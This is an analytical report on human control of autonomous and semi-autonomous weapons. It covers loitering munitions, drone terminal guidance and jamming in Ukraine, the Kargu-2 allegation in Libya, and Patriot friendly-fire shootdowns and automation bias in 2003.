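Much of the work on signed mission permissions exists only on paper. The most developed work on human permission for swarms comes from the Guarded Swarms project. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) describes its design, in which supervisory software enforces authorisation requirements before it sends missions to drones and ground robots. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) presents a digital twin, a software model of the swarm that uses common robot and autopilot software. The system releases a mission only after a person has given approval for a specific threat. A specific threat is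 more definite to judge than a whole class of targets, but somebody has to be reachable after the sensors detect it.

| Design | What a person approves | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Advance control directives (Devitt) | A written directive for a mission | Proposed method |
| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | A signed plan with rules a machine can test | Simulations under way, results not yet published |
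| Autonomous Robotics Compliance (Eide and Holt) | One robot, one class of task, one site | Draft proposal with untested thresholds |
| Robot fleets (Qin and colleagues) | Limits on what robots may ask of one another | Measured against rival designs in civilian scenarios |
| Guarded Swarms (*Guarded Swarms in the Loop*) | A response to a specific threat | Digital twin |

The AULA simulations compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the system, so even good results would not show that the chip works in a jammed drone. Blycha and colleagues have not yet formally proved that the permission ceiling holds at every step of a chain, and they have left the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. Qin and colleagues measured how well their robot fleets contained failures. The fleets outperformed designs that divide each robot into several software agents by nearly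 five standard deviations, but the tests did not include weapons.

None of this public work shows whether any armed force has a weapon in service that checks a signed mission permission on board. The encrypted destruct command used on American test ranges is also authenticated, but it is an order to stop, whereas a mission permission authorises an attack. Armed forces may already sign drone commands or mission files and keep the details secret, as the United States keeps details of its nuclear locks secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that no such weapon exists.

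## Drones that finish the attack after the link is jammed

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes several loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they dive into a target. Its Harpy attacks without an operator's approval, while the operator of its Harop can watch the attack and call it off. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia have since built weapons that give the operator more control than Harpy but less than Harop, mostly because of jamming.

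### Harpy and Harop

Harpy detects the signals of air-defence radars and dives onto their source. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". IAI also advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the radars are. Radar crews often switch off their radars when they fear an attack, so a weapon that can wait overhead has a better chance of detecting a radar when its crew switches it back on.

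Harop has a camera instead of a radar-seeking sensor, and a human operator guides it instead of an autonomous system, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). The operator selects targets over a satellite link while the drone circles, according to FlightGlobal. IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) lists a flight time of nine hours and the ability to abort an attack.

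The last human decision with Harpy is the launch, which permits an attack on any radar that fits the target profile. Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, so that permission cannot be withdrawn and lasts until the drone hits something or runs out of fuel. Harop's operator approves a particular target and can still call off the attack, but only while the link works. IAI advertises Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, which keeps the drone on course but does not protect the operator's link. Jamming that link would therefore remove the human control that distinguishes Harop from Harpy.

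Armies may not use these weapons as the brochures describe. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode. It catalogues 24 loitering munitions, 14 of them designed for use against people. Makers generally say that a human approves each strike, but some of the weapons appear technically able to strike without that approval. IAI sells a smaller munition with both a camera and a radar seeker and offers a choice between human control and fully autonomous operation.

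### The last few hundred metres

Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A radio link usually carries both the video and the pilot's commands. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on Kateryna Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers about how that link fails.

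Russian units put portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and each one drowns out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes ten seconds to cross 250 metres, and during that time the pilot can neither see where it is going nor steer it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's jamming also disrupts its own drones. Hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming. If the link survives, the signal may arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

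Terminal guidance gets round this by having the pilot choose the target from outside the jammer's reach and leaving the final approach to software on the drone. Bondar describes how this works with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. Before the mission, the crew enter a PIN code that switches on the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone cannot use that function without the code.
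2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is disrupting the link. If it gets too bad, the pilot turns on "cruise control", which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
4. The software steers the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

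The PIN is similar to the coded locks on nuclear weapons but simpler, and neither restricts the target, place or time of an attack.

The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for only about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch when the target is in view, and one algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone.

### Holding a target and finding one

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself over roughly the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 25 metres per second, that takes four to 40 seconds. If jamming cuts the link during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack. An artillery crew similarly cannot call back a shell after firing it, but a shell, unlike the drone, does not follow a moving vehicle.

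Software that finds its own target leaves a much larger decision to the machine. In the radar example, the drone might not pick a truck until half an hour after the crew activated it.

The technical difference is smaller, because a drone that tracks vehicles already has a camera and a computer, and recognition software can run on the same kind of hardware. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, detects possible targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. It can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. The company told Bondar that it was working towards full autonomy, and that its autopilot software could accept a mission to find and attack targets inside a set zone without communications.

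One way to tell the difference is to see what the drone does when it loses sight of the truck the pilot chose. If the software breaks off the attack or flies on to the truck's last position, the pilot's choice still limits the attack. If it picks another truck nearby, it has selected a target itself. A US rule, since deleted, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent this when communications failed.

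### How much guidance improves the odds

Bondar's March 2025 study, reported by Breaking Defense (2025), is the usual source for the benefits of terminal guidance. It put the success rate at about 10–20% without guidance and 70–80% with it. These figures are based on agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not on a count of missions. The interviewees included manufacturers with a commercial interest in guidance.

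The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeeded in 10–15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeeded in 30–50%. A rise from 20% to 70% is a 3.5-fold improvement, but if guidance took the best pilots to the same 70–80%, their success rate would rise only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. Much of the benefit is that guidance makes up for a lack of skill. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

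CSIS also reports that crews using guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the success rates, because a crew with a 12% chance per drone needs an average of about eight drones per hit (1 / 0.12 ≈ 8.3), and a crew with a 75% chance needs 1.3. But the drone counts and the success rates may be the same estimate in two forms. Success means hitting within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so a guided drone may hit a tank without destroying it. None of these figures measures how often the pilot or the software attacked the wrong target.

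### Ukraine and Russia by late 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Automated guidance has since spread to larger weapons. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes one-way attack drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Ukraine has used them on a large scale since late 2025, mainly against Russian supply lines. In June 2026 pilots still flew drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch, according to Valle (2026) in the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine").

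Russia has developed similar guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington, reported that the Tyuvik drone's developers say it can strike without a link after an operator has chosen the target. Both countries had trouble making machine vision work on drones. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026) reported that Russia's long-range Geran drones could find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. This makes the drones harder to stop by jamming satellite signals, but it does not choose their targets.

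The evidence that Russia has gone further is mixed. CSIS's 2026 paper on defining autonomy describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as fully autonomous and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems. Yet the same paper says nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Both statements could be true if the V2U picks targets but still needs help with other parts of the mission, but the paper gives no figures for how often it chooses a target by itself.

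Such claims are harder to judge because people use the word "autonomous" loosely. Bode and Watts report that in 2022 a Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, described operations that were "fully robotic" and "without human intervention". But Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean only that nobody is on board. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all of them by remote control.

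### A cable instead of a radio

Armies can also avoid jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass fibre as they fly. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian forces introduced these drones first, according to the Kyiv Independent, and UNITED24 Media dates their active use to 2024. The Atlantic Council credits them with helping to drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region by March 2025.

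The use of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. In May, a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region estimated that 90% of Russian attack drones in the area were fibre-optic (Gwara Media, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. By April 2026, it had received more than 92% of that number again in under four months, or at least 86,000 a month (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, 2026). Supply was short in January, when a National Guard drone commander said that the state directly met at most about a third of units' demand (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026).

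The spool takes up weight that the drone could otherwise use for explosives or batteries. The analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it makes the drone larger, slower and easier to shoot down. Soldiers complained of long preparation and limited range, though Russian spools grew from 20–30 kilometres of cable in 2025 to 50 kilometres in 2026. The cable can also snag or break, so the drone still needs a lost-link behaviour.

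As long as the fibre-optic cable holds, the pilot keeps full control until impact and can abort the attack through the same fibre that carries the steering commands. With terminal guidance, the pilot can't abort during the last few seconds if a jammer is working.

### What the drone does when the link fails

A drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course unless its designers have programmed a response. ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot software that ZIR uses, can be set to make the drone return to its launch point, circle, land or carry on, depending on the type of aircraft. Test ranges add self-destruction. The programmed response determines what happens when an order to abort does not reach the drone.

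| Lost-link behaviour | What happens if someone has ordered an abort |
|---|---|
| Return | The attack ends anyway, but the drone may come back armed. |
| Loiter | The attack pauses, and the order can still take effect if the link returns before the battery runs out. |
| Land | The attack ends, but an armed drone is left on the ground, where nobody can disarm it by radio. |
| Self-destruct | The attack ends for good, and the explosion may harm people below. |
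| Continue | The order has no effect until the link returns, which may be after the strike. |

The best-documented response to jamming in Ukraine is for the drone to continue what it was doing, which can mean very different things. A VGI-9 drone in cruise control only continues its flight, because the pilot has not yet locked on to anything. If the link never returns, the drone has no chosen target to attack, though it may still come down somewhere with its warhead. After lock-on, the drone continues an attack on one object, and an abort order has only seconds to arrive. A drone that searches for its own targets could keep looking for as long as its permission and battery last. A drone without a link cannot detect whether anyone has ordered an abort, so the people who program it have to decide in advance which of these behaviours is acceptable.

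### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts of autonomous weapons say a drone may first have hunted people by itself in Libya. They rely on a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. In 2020 the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish support, drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons used. It wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

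This passage attributes the attacks to remotely flown combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions. It does not identify which weapon hit whom, so it does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person. Even if a Kargu-2 did hit someone, it may have had a working link and an operator who approved the strike. The panel gave no date or place for a particular Kargu-2 attack. News reports often put the event in March 2020, but 27 March is when the government announced its offensive, and the panel listed 27 May as the date the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya was identified.

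In context, the panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The jamming it described was by Turkish equipment, which disabled Haftar's drones, so the passage does not show that jamming had cut the Kargu-2's link.

Some later accounts were more definite than the panel. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described government forces using Kargu-2 drones to strike a retreating column. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) was more careful, noting that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone. An analysis by James Vincent of The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. In it, the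 war studies lecturer Jack McDonald pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the autonomous attack. STM's chief executive said that an operator had to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the company's wider denial. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, which also noted that the allegations came from unnamed people. These denials come from interested parties, and STM had advertised on-board machine learning for use against targets including people. In an ICRC (2023) blog post, Bode and Watts found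 that some other manufacturers also hint at autonomous attack while describing a human in control.

The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who helped bring the case to public attention, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously but nobody knew whether it had. Wreckage or video alone would probably not settle this, because the drone looks the same whether or not an operator is approving its attacks. Investigators would need a record of its autonomy mode, the state of its link and any approval it received. No such record is public, so the case is a serious but unconfirmed allegation of an autonomous killing, and evidence only that the drone may be capable of one.

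### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Jamming by itself gives armies a strong reason to let a drone steer itself through the final approach, but not to let software choose the target. If the pilot can see a tank while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, terminal guidance can take the drone to the tank the pilot chose. Controlling the drone through a cable can also get it past the jammer, and the pilot can still abort the attack.

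The case for autonomous target selection is stronger when the target is mobile and too far away for a drone controlled by cable. Better radio links can help against jamming. The V-BAT reconnaissance drones that the American company Shield AI sent to Ukraine in early summer 2024 used links that changed frequency and transmitted at higher power. Later that year a V-BAT passed a test against seven jammers working at once. In a second trial it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the battery's position for a rocket strike. By then the drone also carried software for navigating without satellite signals, so the links may explain only part of its success. Fitting such equipment to a cheap FPV drone would be harder.

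Satellite links extend the range further but can also fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that disruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. Still, people can control some drones over long distances. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, has flown to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. People mostly control its final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how they maintain the link.

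Tighter preset limits are another answer. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the ICRC called for limits on target types, on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and on its use where civilians are present. Such limits suit attacks on a military radar, which fits a narrow target profile. A refinery is even easier because the drone only has to navigate to a fixed place. Supply convoys are much harder because a military truck can look like a civilian one and may be anywhere on a long road. The military need to attack without a link may therefore be greatest for targets that are hard to describe safely in advance.

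Preset limits also only partly replace a link. A shorter mission over a smaller area reduces the harm from a missed abort order, but the operator still cannot abort the attack while the link is jammed.

Militaries would still want autonomous drones if links never failed, because autonomy can also reduce the number of people needed. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a single FPV strike can occupy three to six people. A fibre-optic drone resists jamming but still needs a pilot. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian defence-industry source claimed in August 2025 that AI allowed one operator to switch between several drones flying in cruise control. An operator steering one of those drones may miss the moment to stop another, even with a working link to it.

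## Whether people use the power to stop: Patriot in 2003 and laboratory studies

An operator can have a working link to a weapon, a display of what it is about to attack and a control that stops it, and still let a mistaken attack go ahead. This happened twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 while soldiers were at the controls, killing three aircrew. The investigations found faulty equipment, overly broad software rules and automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies.

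### To approve or to veto

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. When the radar detects an object, a computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can still abort the interceptor missile once it is in the air.

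The two modes give different results only when the operator does not decide in time. Suppose the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the operator has a 50% chance of accepting the label, a 30% chance of rejecting it and a 20% chance of not deciding in time. Patriot would then fire at the aircraft 50% of the time in semi-automatic mode and 70% of the time in automatic mode. Now suppose the target is a real missile and the chances are 75% for accepting, 5% for rejecting and 20% for not deciding. Patriot would fail to fire at 25% of missiles in semi-automatic mode and 5% in automatic mode.

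These figures are invented, and they assume that people judge equally carefully in both modes, although having to approve a shot may make them check more carefully. They do show that an approval button won't protect the friendly aircraft if the crew accept every label the computer gives them, because Patriot will then fire at it in either mode.

Patriot's designers adapted the firing logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where aircraft are common and harder to tell from threats. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

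That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot hit one. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and continued to rely on it.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

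The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software's definition of such a missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because the definition was based on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have.

The crew's equipment queried the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the Tornado had replied to any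 query during the mission. The Tornado's crew did not know they needed to use the procedures for aircraft without working IFF.

All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference that night, because a power failure that disabled one mode could have disabled the other. Like a jammed drone that hears nothing from its commander, the crew had to interpret silence. A reply would have proved that the aircraft was friendly, but silence could mean an enemy missile or a broken transponder.

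The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired by itself. A better connection would have given the crew a fuller picture of the airspace and made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. The poor connection may also explain why they had no Mode 1 codes.

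The British summary does not name the firing mode, but it describes a crew who decided to launch, which suggests that they approved the shot. Hawley attributes both shootings to reliance on automatic mode. According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the decision time at less than ten seconds. The shorter figure may cover only the last part of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference.

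If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even if they had not identified the aircraft themselves. But they believed a missile was flying at them, and they had been trained to fire early.

The crew also had permission to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The rules of engagement had therefore authorised the crew in advance to fire at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the computer had classified the Tornado as one. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived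 self-defense" and within the rules, and disciplined nobody.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that a Patriot crew mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and decided that it was heading for them. Each report made the soldiers at all three sites more confident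 that the other reports were right.

The agreement between the reports was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they could have had the same cause. Hawley writes that the missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that when two similar radars in the same mode track one aircraft, a pulse from one can reach the other and create a "ghost" missile. If his guess is right, a second battery nearby could help cause the error it appears to confirm.

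Poor communication had contributed to the loss of the Tornado. In this case the links between the batteries and the command centre worked, and the mistake spread through them. IFF may also have mattered less, because if the track was a ghost, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query.

Accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to order a launch. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battle said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same summary, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but does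 not specify which ones. Hawley's version could explain why investigators recorded a launch order that nobody had meant to give, but the public evidence does not settle which account is correct.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, but there was none, and it found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

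After the launch, an operator could still have aborted the interceptor. An Army board recommended reprimanding the directing officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since he doubts that the soldiers knew they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. No source gives the number of seconds available for an abort, so it is hard to judge how feasible one was.

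The standby arrangement used a control meant for preparing launchers as a substitute for approving shots, a flaw unrelated to attention. When units used the control this way, an order to prepare the launchers was also an order to fire, so anyone who did not know the current mode could order a shot while intending only to get ready.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well in its main role in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

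But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two shootings were a small fraction of those sorties, one in 20,500, but they made up 18% of the 11 times that American Patriot units fired. As with the four radar trucks among 200 other vehicles, real targets were so rare that false alarms accounted for a large share of the firings. An operator who has seen the system classify thousands of tracks correctly has good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it classifies a track as a missile.

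The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because the links needed to share and compare radar tracks between different systems did not exist.

### Trained to trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

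They traced the shootings to decisions made years before. As engineers automated more of Patriot, its operators stopped running each step of an engagement and began supervising a computer instead. Nobody worked out in detail what these supervisors were supposed to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training and procedures did not warn them about it.

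Hawley summarises the culture of Patriot crews as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews trained largely by repeating drills until they could do them by rote, and the Army judged them ready when they could complete the drills. The drills included few cases in which the computer was wrong. Inexperienced soldiers often held the key posts, and routine transfers moved them on before they became expert. The RAF inquiry independently found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

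Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He writes that "a warm body" at the control station then meets the requirement for human control. The crew had the authority and the controls to stop both shots, but their training had not prepared them to believe that they should.

Better training would help only up to a point. People are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing goes wrong. Operators who seldom run the system by hand also lose their sense of how it behaves, so they notice trouble later and take longer to intervene. Hawley doubts that anyone can reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably.

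Hawley is not a neutral witness. He had argued against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, later revised as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, and he may be quick to see his warning confirmed. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the "largely automatic" operating protocol and the training of operators to trust the software, and the RAF inquiry listed the same training among the causes it identified.

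*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases, puts more emphasis on how the military buys and develops software. This is compatible with Hawley's explanation. He complains that the Pentagon does most serious testing with real users only when a system is nearly finished and there is little money or time left to change the design.

Inquiries like these can reconstruct an accident in great detail, but nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly refuses to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses Patriot alongside the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Postol refers to numerous false missile tracks during the Iraq war, and Patriot hit only two aircraft, so crews may have rejected some of the other tracks. The two shootings show that human supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate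 how often it does.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force's first response, after the second shooting, was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. It already had operational control of the units. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. The rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at areas the batteries were defending. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

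*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later software setting, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, giving them a chance to reconsider before firing. Because the setting prevents automatic firing, an order to ready the launchers does not become an order to shoot. The Army also tried out a larger command post for each battalion, on the view that two people in a van could no longer make these decisions alone.

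Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught soldiers to question the computer's labels, but they did not make the training much longer. When the Army tested upgraded software with a unit that had trained in 2005 and 2006, Hawley found that mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Some years later the Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team built a course around difficult cases with expert coaching, and it did well in a demonstration. Units bought the training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

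In *Controlling armed robots*, a letter to the same journal, Hawley wrote that after 25 years the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from fully automatic use.

The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft should test its IFF with a ground authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. These measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look like enemies, regardless of how much a Patriot crew trusts a computer.

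### Five minutes without an order to stop

In a more recent case, a stop order came slowly even though people realised that something was wrong. Shortly before midnight on 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet during or after its crew's ejection, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

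At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer with the carrier's strike group noticed that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles by 11:26.

As in 2003, the equipment for telling friend from foe had been unreliable. The data link connecting ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had a history of faults. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Sailors on the *Gettysburg* thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and somebody had tagged the two jets as unknown.

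The published findings do not attribute the firing to an automatic mode, so the case is better evidence about whether people stop a weapon than about automation. An officer who orders a ceasefire has to accept that the ship may be shooting at its own side, and that the order could leave the ship undefended if the threat is real. The *Gettysburg* had been in the area for three days, during a campaign in which Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times.

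Friendly fire still occurs. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Nothing published so far connects either incident to automation bias.

### Redirecting Tomahawks in flight

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can provide a full count of operators' decisions, including the correct ones. Some of the most relevant experiments concern the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Operators could not redirect early versions after launch. They can send the later Tactical Tomahawk new target coordinates in flight if the original target has moved or a more urgent one appears. A Tactical Tomahawk operator may have many minutes to act, unlike a Patriot crew, but has to supervise several missiles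 at once.

One experiment used a two-screen simulation to test how many missiles one person could manage. Each of the 42 participants, all US Navy personnel, supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, reassigning them to urgent targets while also handling other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Air-traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

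The results also pointed to a more general threshold, with performance falling markedly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. An operator controlling *n* missiles that each need *s* seconds of attention a minute is busy for *n* × *s* / 60 of the time. At three seconds each, 14 missiles would reach the threshold (14 × 3 / 60 = 0.7). If each needed six seconds, perhaps because targets kept moving, seven would reach it. A fixed number of weapons per operator is therefore a poor rule, because the safe number falls as the battle becomes busier.

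*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* cites other simulation experiments in which one person controlled anywhere from one to 12 drones, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did for themselves. An operator can manage more drones by only setting their goals than by flying them by hand. The paper proposes a revised model of operator capacity and finds that it can significantly change the predicted upper limit.

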